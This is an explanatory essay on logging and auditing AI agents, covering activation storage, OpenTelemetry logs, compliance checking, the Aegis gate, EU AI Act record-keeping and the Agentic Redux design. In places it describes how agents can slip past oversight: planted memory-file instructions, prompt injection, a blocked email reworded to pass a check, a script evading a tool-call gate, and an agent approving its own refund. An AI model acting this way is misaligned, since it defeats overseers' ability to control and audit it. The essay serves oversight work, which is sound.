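# Full observability and auditability of AI agents: logging internal states and checking constraints afterwards

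## What an agent's internal state is and what recording all of it would take

An AI agent is an AI model, today almost always a large language model, that runs in a loop with software that lets it call tools, keep notes and act on outside systems. Agents delete files, send messages and make payments, and the people who deploy them often learn of a mistake only after it has caused damage. The aim of full observability is to let those people see everything that shapes an agent's behaviour. An agent is auditable if the evidence from a run is enough to reconstruct what the agent did, check its actions against the rules and work out who was responsible.

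Designers who share this aim disagree about what it requires. Some would settle for a record of the agent's actions. Others want agents with no hidden state, which is anything that influences later actions but that nobody can read or reconstruct from the record. Sceptics reply that even a complete record leaves the model's mechanism unexplained, and still others would prefer that operators prove compliance while disclosing as little as possible. Judging between these positions requires knowing what an agent's state consists of.

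### One step of an email agent

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the records are in a folder and the agent has just opened the last file it needs.

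The next step begins in ordinary software called the harness, which puts together one long text, the context. The context contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools, and what the agent has read and written so far, including the file it has just opened. A server splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers.

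Those lists pass through the model's layers, of which a large model has several dozen. Each layer updates the list it receives, using its weights and information from earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights were fixed during training. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The server caches some of the values it has computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The server draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

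The model may first write some paragraphs of reasoning, its chain of thought, which is only a partial record of the computation. Then it writes a tool call, a short structured passage naming the email tool, an address and a message. The harness detects the call, checks it against its permission settings, may prompt the employee to approve it, and passes it to the mail server. The server's reply is added to the context as text, and the loop starts again.

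What an agent does next depends on its weights and its context, among other things, and the context often includes text that the user never reads. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot's model card for its large open-weight model, gives an example. A user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its reasoning but reports only the first three. When the user asks for the other two, the model should answer 215 and 222, which it can do only because the software has passed the earlier reasoning back to it. A log of only the visible replies would not show where those two numbers came from.

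Randomness comes from the way the server draws tokens, and it can also come from arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a server adds them can change the last digits of the result, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is processing. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), a technical report on another Chinese open-weight model, describes code written to keep the output for a token identical to the last bit wherever the token falls in a batch.

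Other influences lie outside the model. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and found an add-on with an instruction to modify MEMORY.md, a file that shapes the agent's behaviour in later sessions. A sentence planted there in March could affect an email written in May. They also cite work by Tiankai Yang and colleagues on agents that serve several users from one shared store, where material saved for one user can affect another user's task even without an attacker. The harness also has an influence because it controls what stays in the context. For one web-research test, Moonshot's harness began to compact the context at 300,000 tokens. Kimi K3 scored 91.2 that way and 90.4 with the full million-token window and no compaction. These average scores are close, but they reveal little about the effect on a single email whose wording depended on a paragraph that the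 harness had dropped.

| What can influence the next action | In the email agent | What ordinary logs hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model version that drafts the message | The model's name |
| Context text | Instructions, customer files, earlier reasoning | Its length; often the content only if the operator opts in |
| Activations and cached values | The numbers behind each word of the draft | Nothing |
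| Sampling randomness and rounding | Which of two likely words the server drew | At most the settings |
| Memory files | A note from an earlier session | Reads and writes that go through a logged tool |
| Surrounding software | Permission rules, context compaction | Some settings |
| Outside systems and other agents | The mailbox, the customer database, a shared store | The results that came back to the agent |

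### What ordinary logs keep

Many of these logs follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span for a language model represents a client's call to a model or service that generates a response or requests a tool call. The span therefore describes the model from outside, as something that takes a prompt and returns a response. A 2025 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* advises against capturing even the user input and model output by default, partly because very long contexts strain the systems that collect the data.

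Commercial agents follow the same pattern. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the events that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can export. When a session starts, Codex records the approval policy and the sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can access. For each tool call, it records whether the call was approved, denied or aborted, and whether that decision came from the user or the configuration. It also records the number of reasoning tokens and the length of the user's prompt, but it leaves out the prompt's text unless the operator turns that on.

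Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes similar records for the desktop agent Cowork: human approvals, the model used for each request, token counts, cost, duration and errors. A shared identifier links every event that follows from one prompt, so an administrator can reconstruct everything the agent did in response. Anthropic also offers spans around each model request and tool execution for developers who build their own agents with its Agent SDK.

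For the email agent, such logs would show that the employee approved the send action at 14:02 and that the mail server accepted the message. With content capture on, they would also include the message and the customer files. They would not contain activations, because the provider of a hosted model does not normally return them to the client.

### Two meanings of observability

In software engineering, observability is the practice of collecting logs, metrics and traces to find out why a system misbehaves, and a system can have more or less of it. In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems using measurements, it is a property that a system either has or lacks. A system has a state x(t) that changes over time and an output y(t) that an observer can measure. It is observable if the outputs over some finite period, together with the known inputs, determine the initial state x(0),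 which means that different initial states always produce different outputs given the same inputs.

A system with two variables is enough to show how this can fail:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.9 x₂(t)
y(t) = x₁(t)

If the system starts at (8, 0), its outputs are 8, 4, 2, 1. It produces the same outputs if it starts at (8, 100), so nobody can learn x₂ from y, however long the log. If the first equation is changed to x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + x₂(t), x₂ affects the output, and its initial value can be calculated from two measurements as x₂(0) = y(1) − 0.5 y(0).

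A general test for linear systems is whether the rows of coefficients relating y(0) and y(1) to the two starting values are independent. Without the leak, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so y(1) adds no information beyond y(0). With the leak, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), so the observer can solve for both variables.

A team can have excellent observability in the software sense and none in the control-theory sense. Recording y every millisecond instead of every second won't help the team determine x₂, which requires a different sensor. An auditor can ignore x₂ if it drives nothing else, but it becomes a concern if it opens a valve that no sensor covers. An unlogged memory file is the same kind of hidden state in an agent.

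*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies the control-theory definition to language models. It treats the context window, the last c tokens of text, as the model's state, and the activations as something the model computes from that state. The paper assumes that each step is deterministic and proves that after t steps an observer can reconstruct the last t tokens of the state from the output, and the whole state once the model has written c tokens. An observer who also knows the starting text can reconstruct the state at every moment. This works because such a model has no working memory apart from its text. Whatever it writes becomes part of the state, and older tokens eventually drop out of the window. The result fails when there is a system prompt the user cannot see, because different internal histories can then lead to the same visible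 output.

The theorem covers a model on its own, without memory files, a mail server or a harness that rewrites the context. Part of it also applies to agents. As long as a model passes only tokens from one step to the next, the weights and the complete context determine its activations (leaving rounding aside), so the activations are not an independent source of influence. Hidden state in such an agent comes mostly from text left out of the record and from things outside the model.

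### Three readings of "no hidden state"

A developer who promises an agent with no hidden state could mean that the operator stores all of the agent's internal state, that an auditor can reconstruct it, or that somebody understands it.

Storing everything would mean writing the activations and cached values for every token to disk. Servers don't normally do this, and some newer designs retain even less than older ones. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep a running state of fixed size. These layers update the same block of numbers with each new token instead of adding an entry to a cache, as a conventional attention layer does, so earlier values are lost unless they have been copied.

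Reconstruction requires storing much less. The operator keeps the weights, the full context and the settings, and anyone who needs the activations runs the model again on the same text. How far this can replace storing the activations depends on how trustworthy the records are. Engineers already recompute some data instead of storing it to reduce costs. When many requests begin with the same long text, DeepSeek's servers keep the compressed part of the cache on disk and reuse it. The uncompressed part, which gives each layer detailed information about the most recent 128 tokens, would take up about eight times as much space. An operator can store all of the uncompressed part, store it at intervals, or store none and recompute it when needed. For the 61-layer version of the model, storing none means running 128 × 61, or 7,808, tokens through the model again.

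Understanding activations is harder than recording or reconstructing them. Someone who has every activation behind the leaked email has a very large table of unlabeled numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives an idea of how much work labeling them takes. It is a set of tools that break the activations of Google's Gemma 3 models into parts that a researcher can try to interpret, such as one that appears to represent online scams. To make the tools for models of up to 27 billion parameters, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. A full archive of activations provides data for this kind of research but does not replace it. An operator with the weights and a complete transcript could meet the demand for reconstruction with a small archive and without understanding the activations.

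### How much space the activations need

The size of the full archive is easy to estimate. Take a model with 61 layers, keep one activation vector of 7,168 numbers per layer, and use two bytes for each number:

61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes, or about 0.87 MB per token.

The activations for a million tokens take up about 0.87 TB. The text of those tokens, at roughly four bytes each, takes up 4 MB, so the activations need more than 200,000 times as much space. If the email agent processed 40,000 tokens in a full run, its text would take up 160 kB and its activations 35 GB.

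DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's *Kimi K2.6* both have these dimensions, with 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Kimi K3 has the same width but 93 layers, which raises the figure to 1.33 MB per token. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, also has 93 layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 both accept a million tokens of context, so one long run can reach these totals.

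Counting one vector per layer also gives only a minimum size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes four parallel vectors from layer to layer, where older designs pass one. Each layer also computes 128 attention queries of 512 numbers each, 65,536 in all, and its seven active sub-networks ("experts") each produce another 3,072 numbers. Including all of these brings the total to about 14 MB per token, which still excludes the cache and several other intermediate results.

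| What the operator stores | Per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4 bytes | 4 MB |
| One vector per layer, 61 layers | 0.87 MB | 0.87 TB |
| One vector per layer, 93 layers (Kimi K3) | 1.33 MB | 1.33 TB |
| All four parallel vectors (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 3.5 MB | 3.5 TB |
| The same, plus attention queries and expert values | 14 MB | 14 TB |

Recording all of this is physically possible. The 110 petabytes that Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2 would hold about 126,000 runs of a million tokens at 0.87 TB each. But that was one research project, and a service that handled that many runs a day would need as much new space every day. DeepSeek's engineers call it inefficient to store even the full uncompressed cache, because the disks would write a lot of data and read back very little. The imbalance would be greater in an archive for auditors, since hardly anyone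 would open it until something had gone wrong.

Paying to store activations would also not be enough to trace a problem that began outside the model. Someone able to read all fourteen terabytes might find that a line from MEMORY.md influenced the email, but could not tell from them who had put the line there.

### Checking actions against a policy

The point of keeping a record is to test the agent's actions against a policy, the rule that fixes what the agent may do. Some notation helps here. Let h be the history of a run up to a given moment, as a sequence of steps. Nian and colleagues describe a step by its type, its input and output, the time, and its context, such as the state of an approval or the chain of callers. A policy assigns to each history the set of actions that it allows next, the admissible set A(h). If the agent takes the actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and hₜ₋₁ stands for everything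 that happened before action aₜ, then the run complies with the policy exactly when

aₜ ∈ A(hₜ₋₁) for every t from 1 to n.

A post hoc check tests this condition after the run, while a runtime guard tests it on each action and blocks any action that fails.

The set of admissible actions has to depend on the history because the same action can be allowed on one occasion and forbidden on another. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example in which two agents share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Both payments are admissible at the start, but once either agent has paid, the other's payment is no longer admissible. If each agent looks only at its own part of the system, both may pay, for a total of $105,000. An auditor who checked the two agents' logs separately would find a permitted payment in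 each, so the auditor needs a single history covering both agents to find the breach.

*SecureGARD* (2026), a proposal for governing agents that use tools, shows one way to compute such a set. The system keeps a list of requirements for each action and a list of facts it has verified, and it removes the verified facts from the requirements to find what is missing. If the email tool requires the employee's approval and that approval has not been verified, the action has to wait, and the agent may try to obtain it. If nobody has authorised an action, the system treats it as forbidden rather than waiting. The system adds a fact to the list only after an observation has confirmed it, so having a tool that could report an approval does not count as having the approval.

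An auditor works from the recorded history, which may leave out part of what happened. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether the email was in the admissible set. For such cases, Nian and colleagues allow a third verdict, "undecidable", beside "comply" and "violate". Checking this rule requires only the tool call, the approval and their order in time, so recording the activations would not change the result. Activations could matter for rules that depend on what a message means or why the agent sent it.

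Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Auditing is the investigator's work of reconstructing the run, checking the policy and assigning responsibility on the morning after the email. Auditability is whether the system had by then produced, preserved and exposed enough trustworthy evidence for that work. Accountability is the goal, a finding on whether the email broke the rules and on whether the employee, the agent, an add-on or an outside service was responsible. Much of the outcome depends on choices engineers made before the run, because an investigator cannot recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere.

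## The view that a record of actions is enough

The least demanding view of full observability is that auditors need a good record of what an agent did to the world but don't need to inspect its activations. Nian and colleagues argue for this view in detail in *Auditable Agents*. They want a record of every policy-relevant action, such as a tool call, a request to an outside service, a file operation, a database query, an approval, or a handover from one agent to another.

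### Why actions are the unit

An agent that considers sending a customer's address to a stranger but doesn't send it has harmed nobody. A model can do harm only by affecting something outside itself. The email agent can do that only through the harness, which runs its tool calls and displays its replies. Ordinary software can record everything that passes through the harness.

Actions are also few and discrete. The 40,000-token run whose activations would fill 35 GB might contain a dozen tool calls, each with a name, arguments, a time and a result. A company's rules, such as who may make a payment and which messages need approval, are about actions rather than activations, so an auditor can check the record against them directly.

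Responsibility also attaches to actions. Whether deleting a folder is harmful depends on whether its owner asked for it. Nian and colleagues cite Shawn Li and Yue Zhao, who attribute the harm agents do to the gap between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted. According to Li and Zhao, that gap does not appear in the text the model reads. If so, examining the model more closely would not reveal it, and an auditor has to compare the action with the permissions.

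Many failures also begin outside the model. For example, an outside service changes its behaviour, an add-on receives an update, or an employee approves a message without reading it. Nian and colleagues therefore reject the idea that better-aligned models will make audits less important. Even a perfectly aligned model can't be audited if the software around it keeps poor records. Recording actions is also more practical, because an operator who rents a hosted model usually can't obtain its activations but can log its tool calls without the provider's help and keep the same log format after switching models.

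Even on this view, the usual logs record too little. A dashboard can list every prompt and tool name but omit the approvals, the kind of data involved and the caller's identity. Nian and colleagues therefore disagree with people who consider existing observability tools sufficient.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of a sound audit as a verdict with five parts:

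V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit and c is its context. The finding ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a separate condition.

| Condition | The auditor's question | What the email agent's record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The query, the address and the text of each message |
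| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Blocked attempts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Every field that the rules refer to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The employee, the agent and any add-on or service involved |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

A list of completed actions can omit events that an auditor needs, as the email agent illustrates. Suppose the log shows only that the agent queried the customer records and then sent an email. It omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without these events, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check.

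Action recoverability can fail because the record omits an action or leaves out necessary details about it. For example, a log may show that the agent called a database but omit the query and the data that came back. Nian and colleagues measure the two problems separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the average share of necessary fields recorded for those actions. Suppose the email run has five relevant actions: the query, a request to an outside service, the blocked attempt, the approval and the final email. A log with only the query, the request and the final email has a coverage of 3/5, or 60%. If each action needs four fields, and the query's entry is missing two while the other two entries are complete, fidelity is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 83%.

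Lifecycle coverage concerns which phases of a run the log shows. This run has four phases (gathering data, the first attempt, approval and sending), and the log shows two. Nian and colleagues also count the steps in the missing phases, because a log that covers nine phases out of ten may be missing one step or a thousand. They acknowledge a weakness in this measure. If a log contains no approval, the auditor may not know whether nobody approved the email or nobody recorded the approval. The harness could remove this doubt by marking the start and end of every phase, even those in which nothing happened.

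Policy checkability means that a machine could determine from the recorded fields whether the agent followed a policy. The framework limits this to structural policies, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval, or that no outside network call may follow access to certain data unless the agent has sanitised the data. A single missing field can make such a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

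This limit affects the email example because the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have, and whether a sentence gives away a customer's identity is a semantic question. Nian and colleagues list this among their open problems. Their framework can establish that a person approved the email but not that it was harmless. But the action record still contains the text, so a human reviewer can judge it without any activations.

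Responsibility attribution requires a record of the whole chain behind an action. Agent A may hand a task to agent B, which picks an add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, the auditor knows which agent made the call but not who started the task or how the add-on was chosen. The other four conditions depend on evidence integrity, since an operator who can silently edit the log can alter the evidence for any of them. Nian and colleagues grade evidence integrity on a scale from no protection to digital signatures.

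A run counts as auditable when its measures pass thresholds the operator sets. The paper gives no guidance on where to set them, and most of the measures are averages, which can hide a single important gap. If a run has 200 actions and only the approval is missing from the record, coverage is 99.5%, but nobody can check whether the run followed the rule on approvals. For accountability, Nian and colleagues therefore add the stricter requirement that the auditor be able to determine from the record whether the run complied with every relevant policy, and to trace responsibility for each violation.

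They also argue that the list needs no sixth condition. They treat timeliness as part of policy checkability, and privacy as a limit on how operators collect evidence rather than a component of auditability. Their argument is informal, and they have no proof that the list is complete.

### A scan of public agent code

To find out how far existing agents are from meeting these conditions, Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit, a program that searches an agent's source code for security flaws without running it. Among other things, it traces text written by the model to the functions that act on it and looks for exposed passwords and keys. They report results for six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct.

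The scan produced 617 findings. The program rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept the model's text without validating it, so an attacker who influences the model could run commands or extract data.

Nian and colleagues use security as a proxy for auditability, which none of these findings measures directly. They argue that a system with unvalidated tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records, and that a system whose agents do not authenticate each other cannot support attribution. The claim about attribution is plausible, since an auditor cannot assign an action to an agent whose identity anyone could fake. The claim about tool inputs is weaker. A tool that runs any command the model writes is dangerous, but the harness can still log each command word for word. Security also doesn't guarantee a record, since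 a very secure program may log nothing.

Some of the findings may also be false positives. In a separate scan of the assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the program, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of these concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. The researchers had confirmed 31 of the remaining 65 findings, and the other 34 still needed manual review. The error rate may be different for the six projects, but this result is a reason to give more weight to the 134 high-confidence findings than to the total.

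The choice of projects also limits how widely the result applies. Generative Agents simulates human behaviour and MLAgentBench tests agents on machine-learning experiments, so neither resembles a product that a company would give access to its customer records. The scan covered no commercial agents, some of which may have internal audit systems that outsiders can't see.

In the same paper, Nian and colleagues checked eleven earlier benchmarks, tools and frameworks against the five conditions and found none that met them all. Only two protected their records against undetected changes. They made the ratings themselves, based on what each publication specifies or implements, which may differ from what operators do in practice.

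### A gate that also writes the record

The second source of evidence is Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools. When the model writes a tool call, Aegis extracts all the text from the arguments, including nested ones, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. Whatever the outcome, it writes a signed entry with the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision.

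Nian and colleagues report that Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks and blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect. The attacks included unauthorised tool use, data theft and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice these delays, because a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

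The speed result is the most convincing of these. Checking fifty tool calls would delay an agent by about 0.4 seconds, which removes one common reason for not checking every call. The figure excludes the time a person needs to review a call that Aegis has put on hold, which could be minutes or hours.

The attack result is harder to interpret. The 48 attacks were curated rather than randomly sampled from real ones, and an attacker who knows the rules can look for wording that gets past them. Even for a random sample of that size, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6% at the 95% confidence level.

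The false positive rate depends on the harmless calls in the test, which were database reads, file reads, requests to outside services and text processing. A gate matters most for actions such as sending emails, making payments and deleting files, and ordinary uses of these may look more suspicious than reading a file. Even a 1.2% rate would mean about twelve unwarranted interventions a day for an agent that made 1,000 calls a day.

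Aegis also does not meet all five conditions. It records which agent made a call and in which session, but only part of the chain of delegation behind the call. It also has no built-in way to recover events when logs are missing. Nian and colleagues disclose both limitations in an "auditability card", a set of six questions that they want developers to answer for every agent system.

They acknowledge two larger limits. Agent Audit and Aegis both come from their own group, so independent replication would strengthen the results. They also have not carried out a complete audit, in which an investigator takes a deployed agent with a known violation, measures all five conditions and reaches a verdict. They have shown that a fast gate can produce detailed records, but they have not tested whether an auditor could use those records to settle a dispute about an email.

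### When the act cannot be undone

One objection to checking an agent's actions afterwards is that the check may come too late. An auditor can establish the next morning that an email broke a rule, but the recipient has already read it. Nor can an audit recover a payment that a fraudster has withdrawn or restore a deleted database that has no backup. On this view, developers should focus on blocking harmful actions, and audits are of secondary value.

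Nian and colleagues agree that blocking is very important but deny that it competes with auditing. Somebody still has to be able to explain why the gate blocked an action, trace the actions it allowed and find out who overrode it. Their stronger argument is that one mechanism can do both jobs. A gate that decides whether an email is in the admissible set needs the same facts that an auditor would need later, such as the recipient, the text and the approval status. Once the software has gathered these facts, storing them takes little extra work. For structural rules, this largely answers the objection, because an operator who builds the gate also gets most of the audit record.

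The two tasks differ when an auditor will have information that the gate lacks. A gate must decide within milliseconds, while an auditor can use facts that emerge later, such as the recipient's complaint or the discovery that an add-on was malicious. An audit cannot undo the first email, but it can stop the agent from sending many more like it. It is also the main way to find out that a rule was badly written, since the gate enforces the rule either way.

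Using one mechanism to both block and record actions has a drawback that Nian and colleagues do not discuss. If the agent runs a script that opens its own network connection, a gate that monitors tool calls captures the command that started the script but may not capture anything the script sends. The operator then loses both the chance to block the message and the record of it. A separate source, such as the mail server's own log, would not have the same gap.

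Human approval is the usual safeguard for irreversible actions, but it is slow, and people approve things they should not. In the example, a person did approve the second email. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, describe an alternative from OpenAI: a ledger of the agent's actions that users could check without approving every step. This is reasonable for actions that users can reverse, such as saving a draft or moving a file. Waiting for approval is easier to justify before an email leaves the company.

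### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act also relies on a record of events. Its Article 12, which Bengio and colleagues cite as the most explicit official rule on record-keeping, requires a high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks and significant modifications, monitoring the product after it goes on the market, and letting the organisation using the system oversee its operation. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. All of this information concerns events and the people involved, and none of it requires recording activations.

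Article 12 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the change.

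Systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The high-risk categories would include an agent that screens job applicants, but normally not one that drafts emails to customers.

The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office do more than read logs. For systems it supervises, the office may inspect premises and copy records, order an operator to keep data and documents, and demand access to an AI system and explanations of it. The text does not limit that access to the system's actions, so a regulator could start with a record of events and then ask for more.

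### What the draft standards add

The Act largely leaves the contents of a log to technical standards, two of which are in preparation. Once the EU has cited the European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with Article 12. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the European draft on logging, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. It refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, already lists the international text with the year 2026, next to a European version that is still a final draft.

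The European draft's definition of traceability requires logs that allow a reconstruction good enough for an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This differs from testing whether each action was admissible. An email agent could pass the draft's test and still break its employer's rule on approvals, because sending emails is what the agent is for. The draft does help with one problem that Nian and colleagues leave open, because its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. A missing approval can therefore count as an event.

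For irreversible harm, the European draft requires the provider to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This helps people trace harm that comes to light slowly, such as a biased hiring decision, but does not prevent it.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, makes risk the main criterion for choosing which events to log. Providers have to explain and justify their choice in the technical documentation. The draft's list of things that logs can include has snapshots of a model's state, but these are optional. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is a difficulty for any view that depends on choosing the right fields in advance, and the draft therefore includes a clause on continually reassessing the choice.

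Work elsewhere is less advanced. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announces separate sets of controls for single agents and for multi-agent systems. These cover cybersecurity as a whole, so logging would be only one part of them.

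The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has received several proposals on agent records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a record with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level, and cites the AI Act as a reason for the format. Sharif submitted it as an individual, and it has no formal standing as a standard. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

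*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Birkholz, 2026) addresses the gap that Aegis leaves. It proposes to link what the user intended, who delegated the task, what they authorised and what the agent executed. Its first version was due to expire on 19 November 2026. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft from February, proposes a format for records of an agent's conversations and relates it to the record-keeping rules of major compliance frameworks.

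In the Singapore Consensus, prepared with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio and colleagues make auditability one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They say authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions. They advise developers to record the same items as Nian and colleagues (inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes), plus reasoning traces, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. Google's guidance, which they cite, calls for logging intermediate reasoning steps only "where feasible" and warns that logs can become a target for attackers because they may contain sensitive data. For the blocked email, a reasoning trace might show whether the agent rewrote the message to protect the customer or to get it past the check, if the trace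 reflects how the agent reached its decision.

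## The view that an agent should be built without hidden state

Better logging cannot guarantee that an agent's written reasoning reflects what drove its actions. Some designers therefore want to move all of the agent's state out of the model and into ordinary software, in named fields such as balances, approvals and open tasks. The model reads some of these fields, proposes a change and carries nothing over to the next step. An auditor can then read the agent's entire state at any moment and follow every change to it.

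### One component that changes the state

The most detailed version of this idea is Agentic Redux, an architecture Sterling proposes for cases like the two agents with a shared budget. It is named after Redux, Dan Abramov's software library for web pages. If someone opens a page in two browser tabs and ticks a box in one, the box may still look empty in the other. Redux prevents this by keeping one central copy of the state, which the parts of the page can display but cannot change on their own.

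Agentic Redux treats agents in the same way. Each subagent sees only a slice of the global state, made up of the fields its job requires. It may consult a language model or other tools before it proposes an action, but it cannot send messages to other subagents. The proposal goes to the "meta-agent", which is a deterministic checking program and not a language model. The meta-agent sees the whole state, and no other component can change it. It takes one proposal at a time:

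1. It computes the candidate state, meaning the state that the action would produce.
2. It tests the candidate against a list of invariants, which are conditions that every state must satisfy.
3. If the candidate passes them all, it becomes the new state. At the first failure, the meta-agent stops and keeps the old state. It then either rejects the proposal or escalates it to a person, depending on how the designer wrote that invariant.
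4. It adds one entry to an append-only ledger.

Each entry contains an identifier, the time, the outcome (approved, rejected or escalated) and the proposed action. If an invariant failed, the entry also contains the invariant's name and a message explaining the failure.

Sterling designed this for medical billing in Arizona, where the number of precise drug tests that the state's AHCCCS programme covers depends on how long ago a patient last tested positive. Suppose a patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days has a negative precise test on 23 March. On 26 March a cheaper screening test detects opioids, so the clinic orders another precise test. A billing agent with slightly old data would treat this test as covered, since patients in the 90-day group may have three precise tests in 90 days. But the positive screening has just moved the patient to a group that may have only one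 a week. The meta-agent can catch the error because it has access to both the clinical and billing fields.

### A refund agent

For example, a shop's refund agent has a state with a balance, which is the money left for refunds, and an approval field. The shop's rules are that the balance may not fall below zero and that a manager must approve any refund that brings one customer's total above $100.

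Sterling's invariants test only the candidate state. They cannot see the action that led to it or the state before it. With only a balance and an approval field, the second rule is impossible to check, because a balance of $350 could result from one refund of $150 or from two refunds of $75 to different customers. The designer therefore has to add a field for the total refunded to each customer. The two invariants are then:

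FUNDS: balance ≥ 0
APPROVAL: refunded ≤ 100, or approved = yes

The agent makes two proposals for the same customer.

| | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund $80 | Refund $150 |
| State before | balance 500, refunded 0, approved no | balance 420, refunded 80, approved no |
| Candidate state | balance 420, refunded 80, approved no | balance 270, refunded 230, approved no |
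| FUNDS | Pass | Pass |
| APPROVAL | Pass | Fail |
| State after | balance 420, refunded 80, approved no | No change |

The ledger gains two entries:

| Entry | Time | Outcome | Action | Failed invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | Approved | Refund $80 | None |
| 2 | 10:05 | Rejected | Refund $150 | APPROVAL: more than $100 needs approval |

Neither entry includes the balance, but an auditor can recompute it by starting from $500 and replaying the approved actions. This works because the same action applied to the same state at the same recorded time always gives the same result.

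The two invariants in this example don't stop the refund agent from approving its own refund. If the agent can propose "set approved to yes", the candidate state passes both invariants, and the $150 refund then passes too. The system never enters a forbidden state, even though no manager has approved the refund. Every action in Sterling's design belongs to a role, so the designer has to reserve the approval action for the manager.

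### What the proofs establish

Sterling's main theorem is that if the initial state satisfies every invariant, so does every state the system can reach. Because language models are unpredictable, Sterling supposes that an "oracle" supplies every model reply, tool result and scheduling choice, and proves the theorem for every possible sequence of these. The theorem therefore holds even if the model hallucinates, follows an attacker's instructions or is malicious. The proof is by induction. The first state satisfies the invariants by assumption, and each later step either leaves the state unchanged or replaces it with a candidate that has passed every test.

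Under a second theorem, every decision adds exactly one entry to the ledger, nothing else adds entries, and no entry changes afterwards. Each entry correctly records the action, the time, the outcome and the failed invariant, if any.

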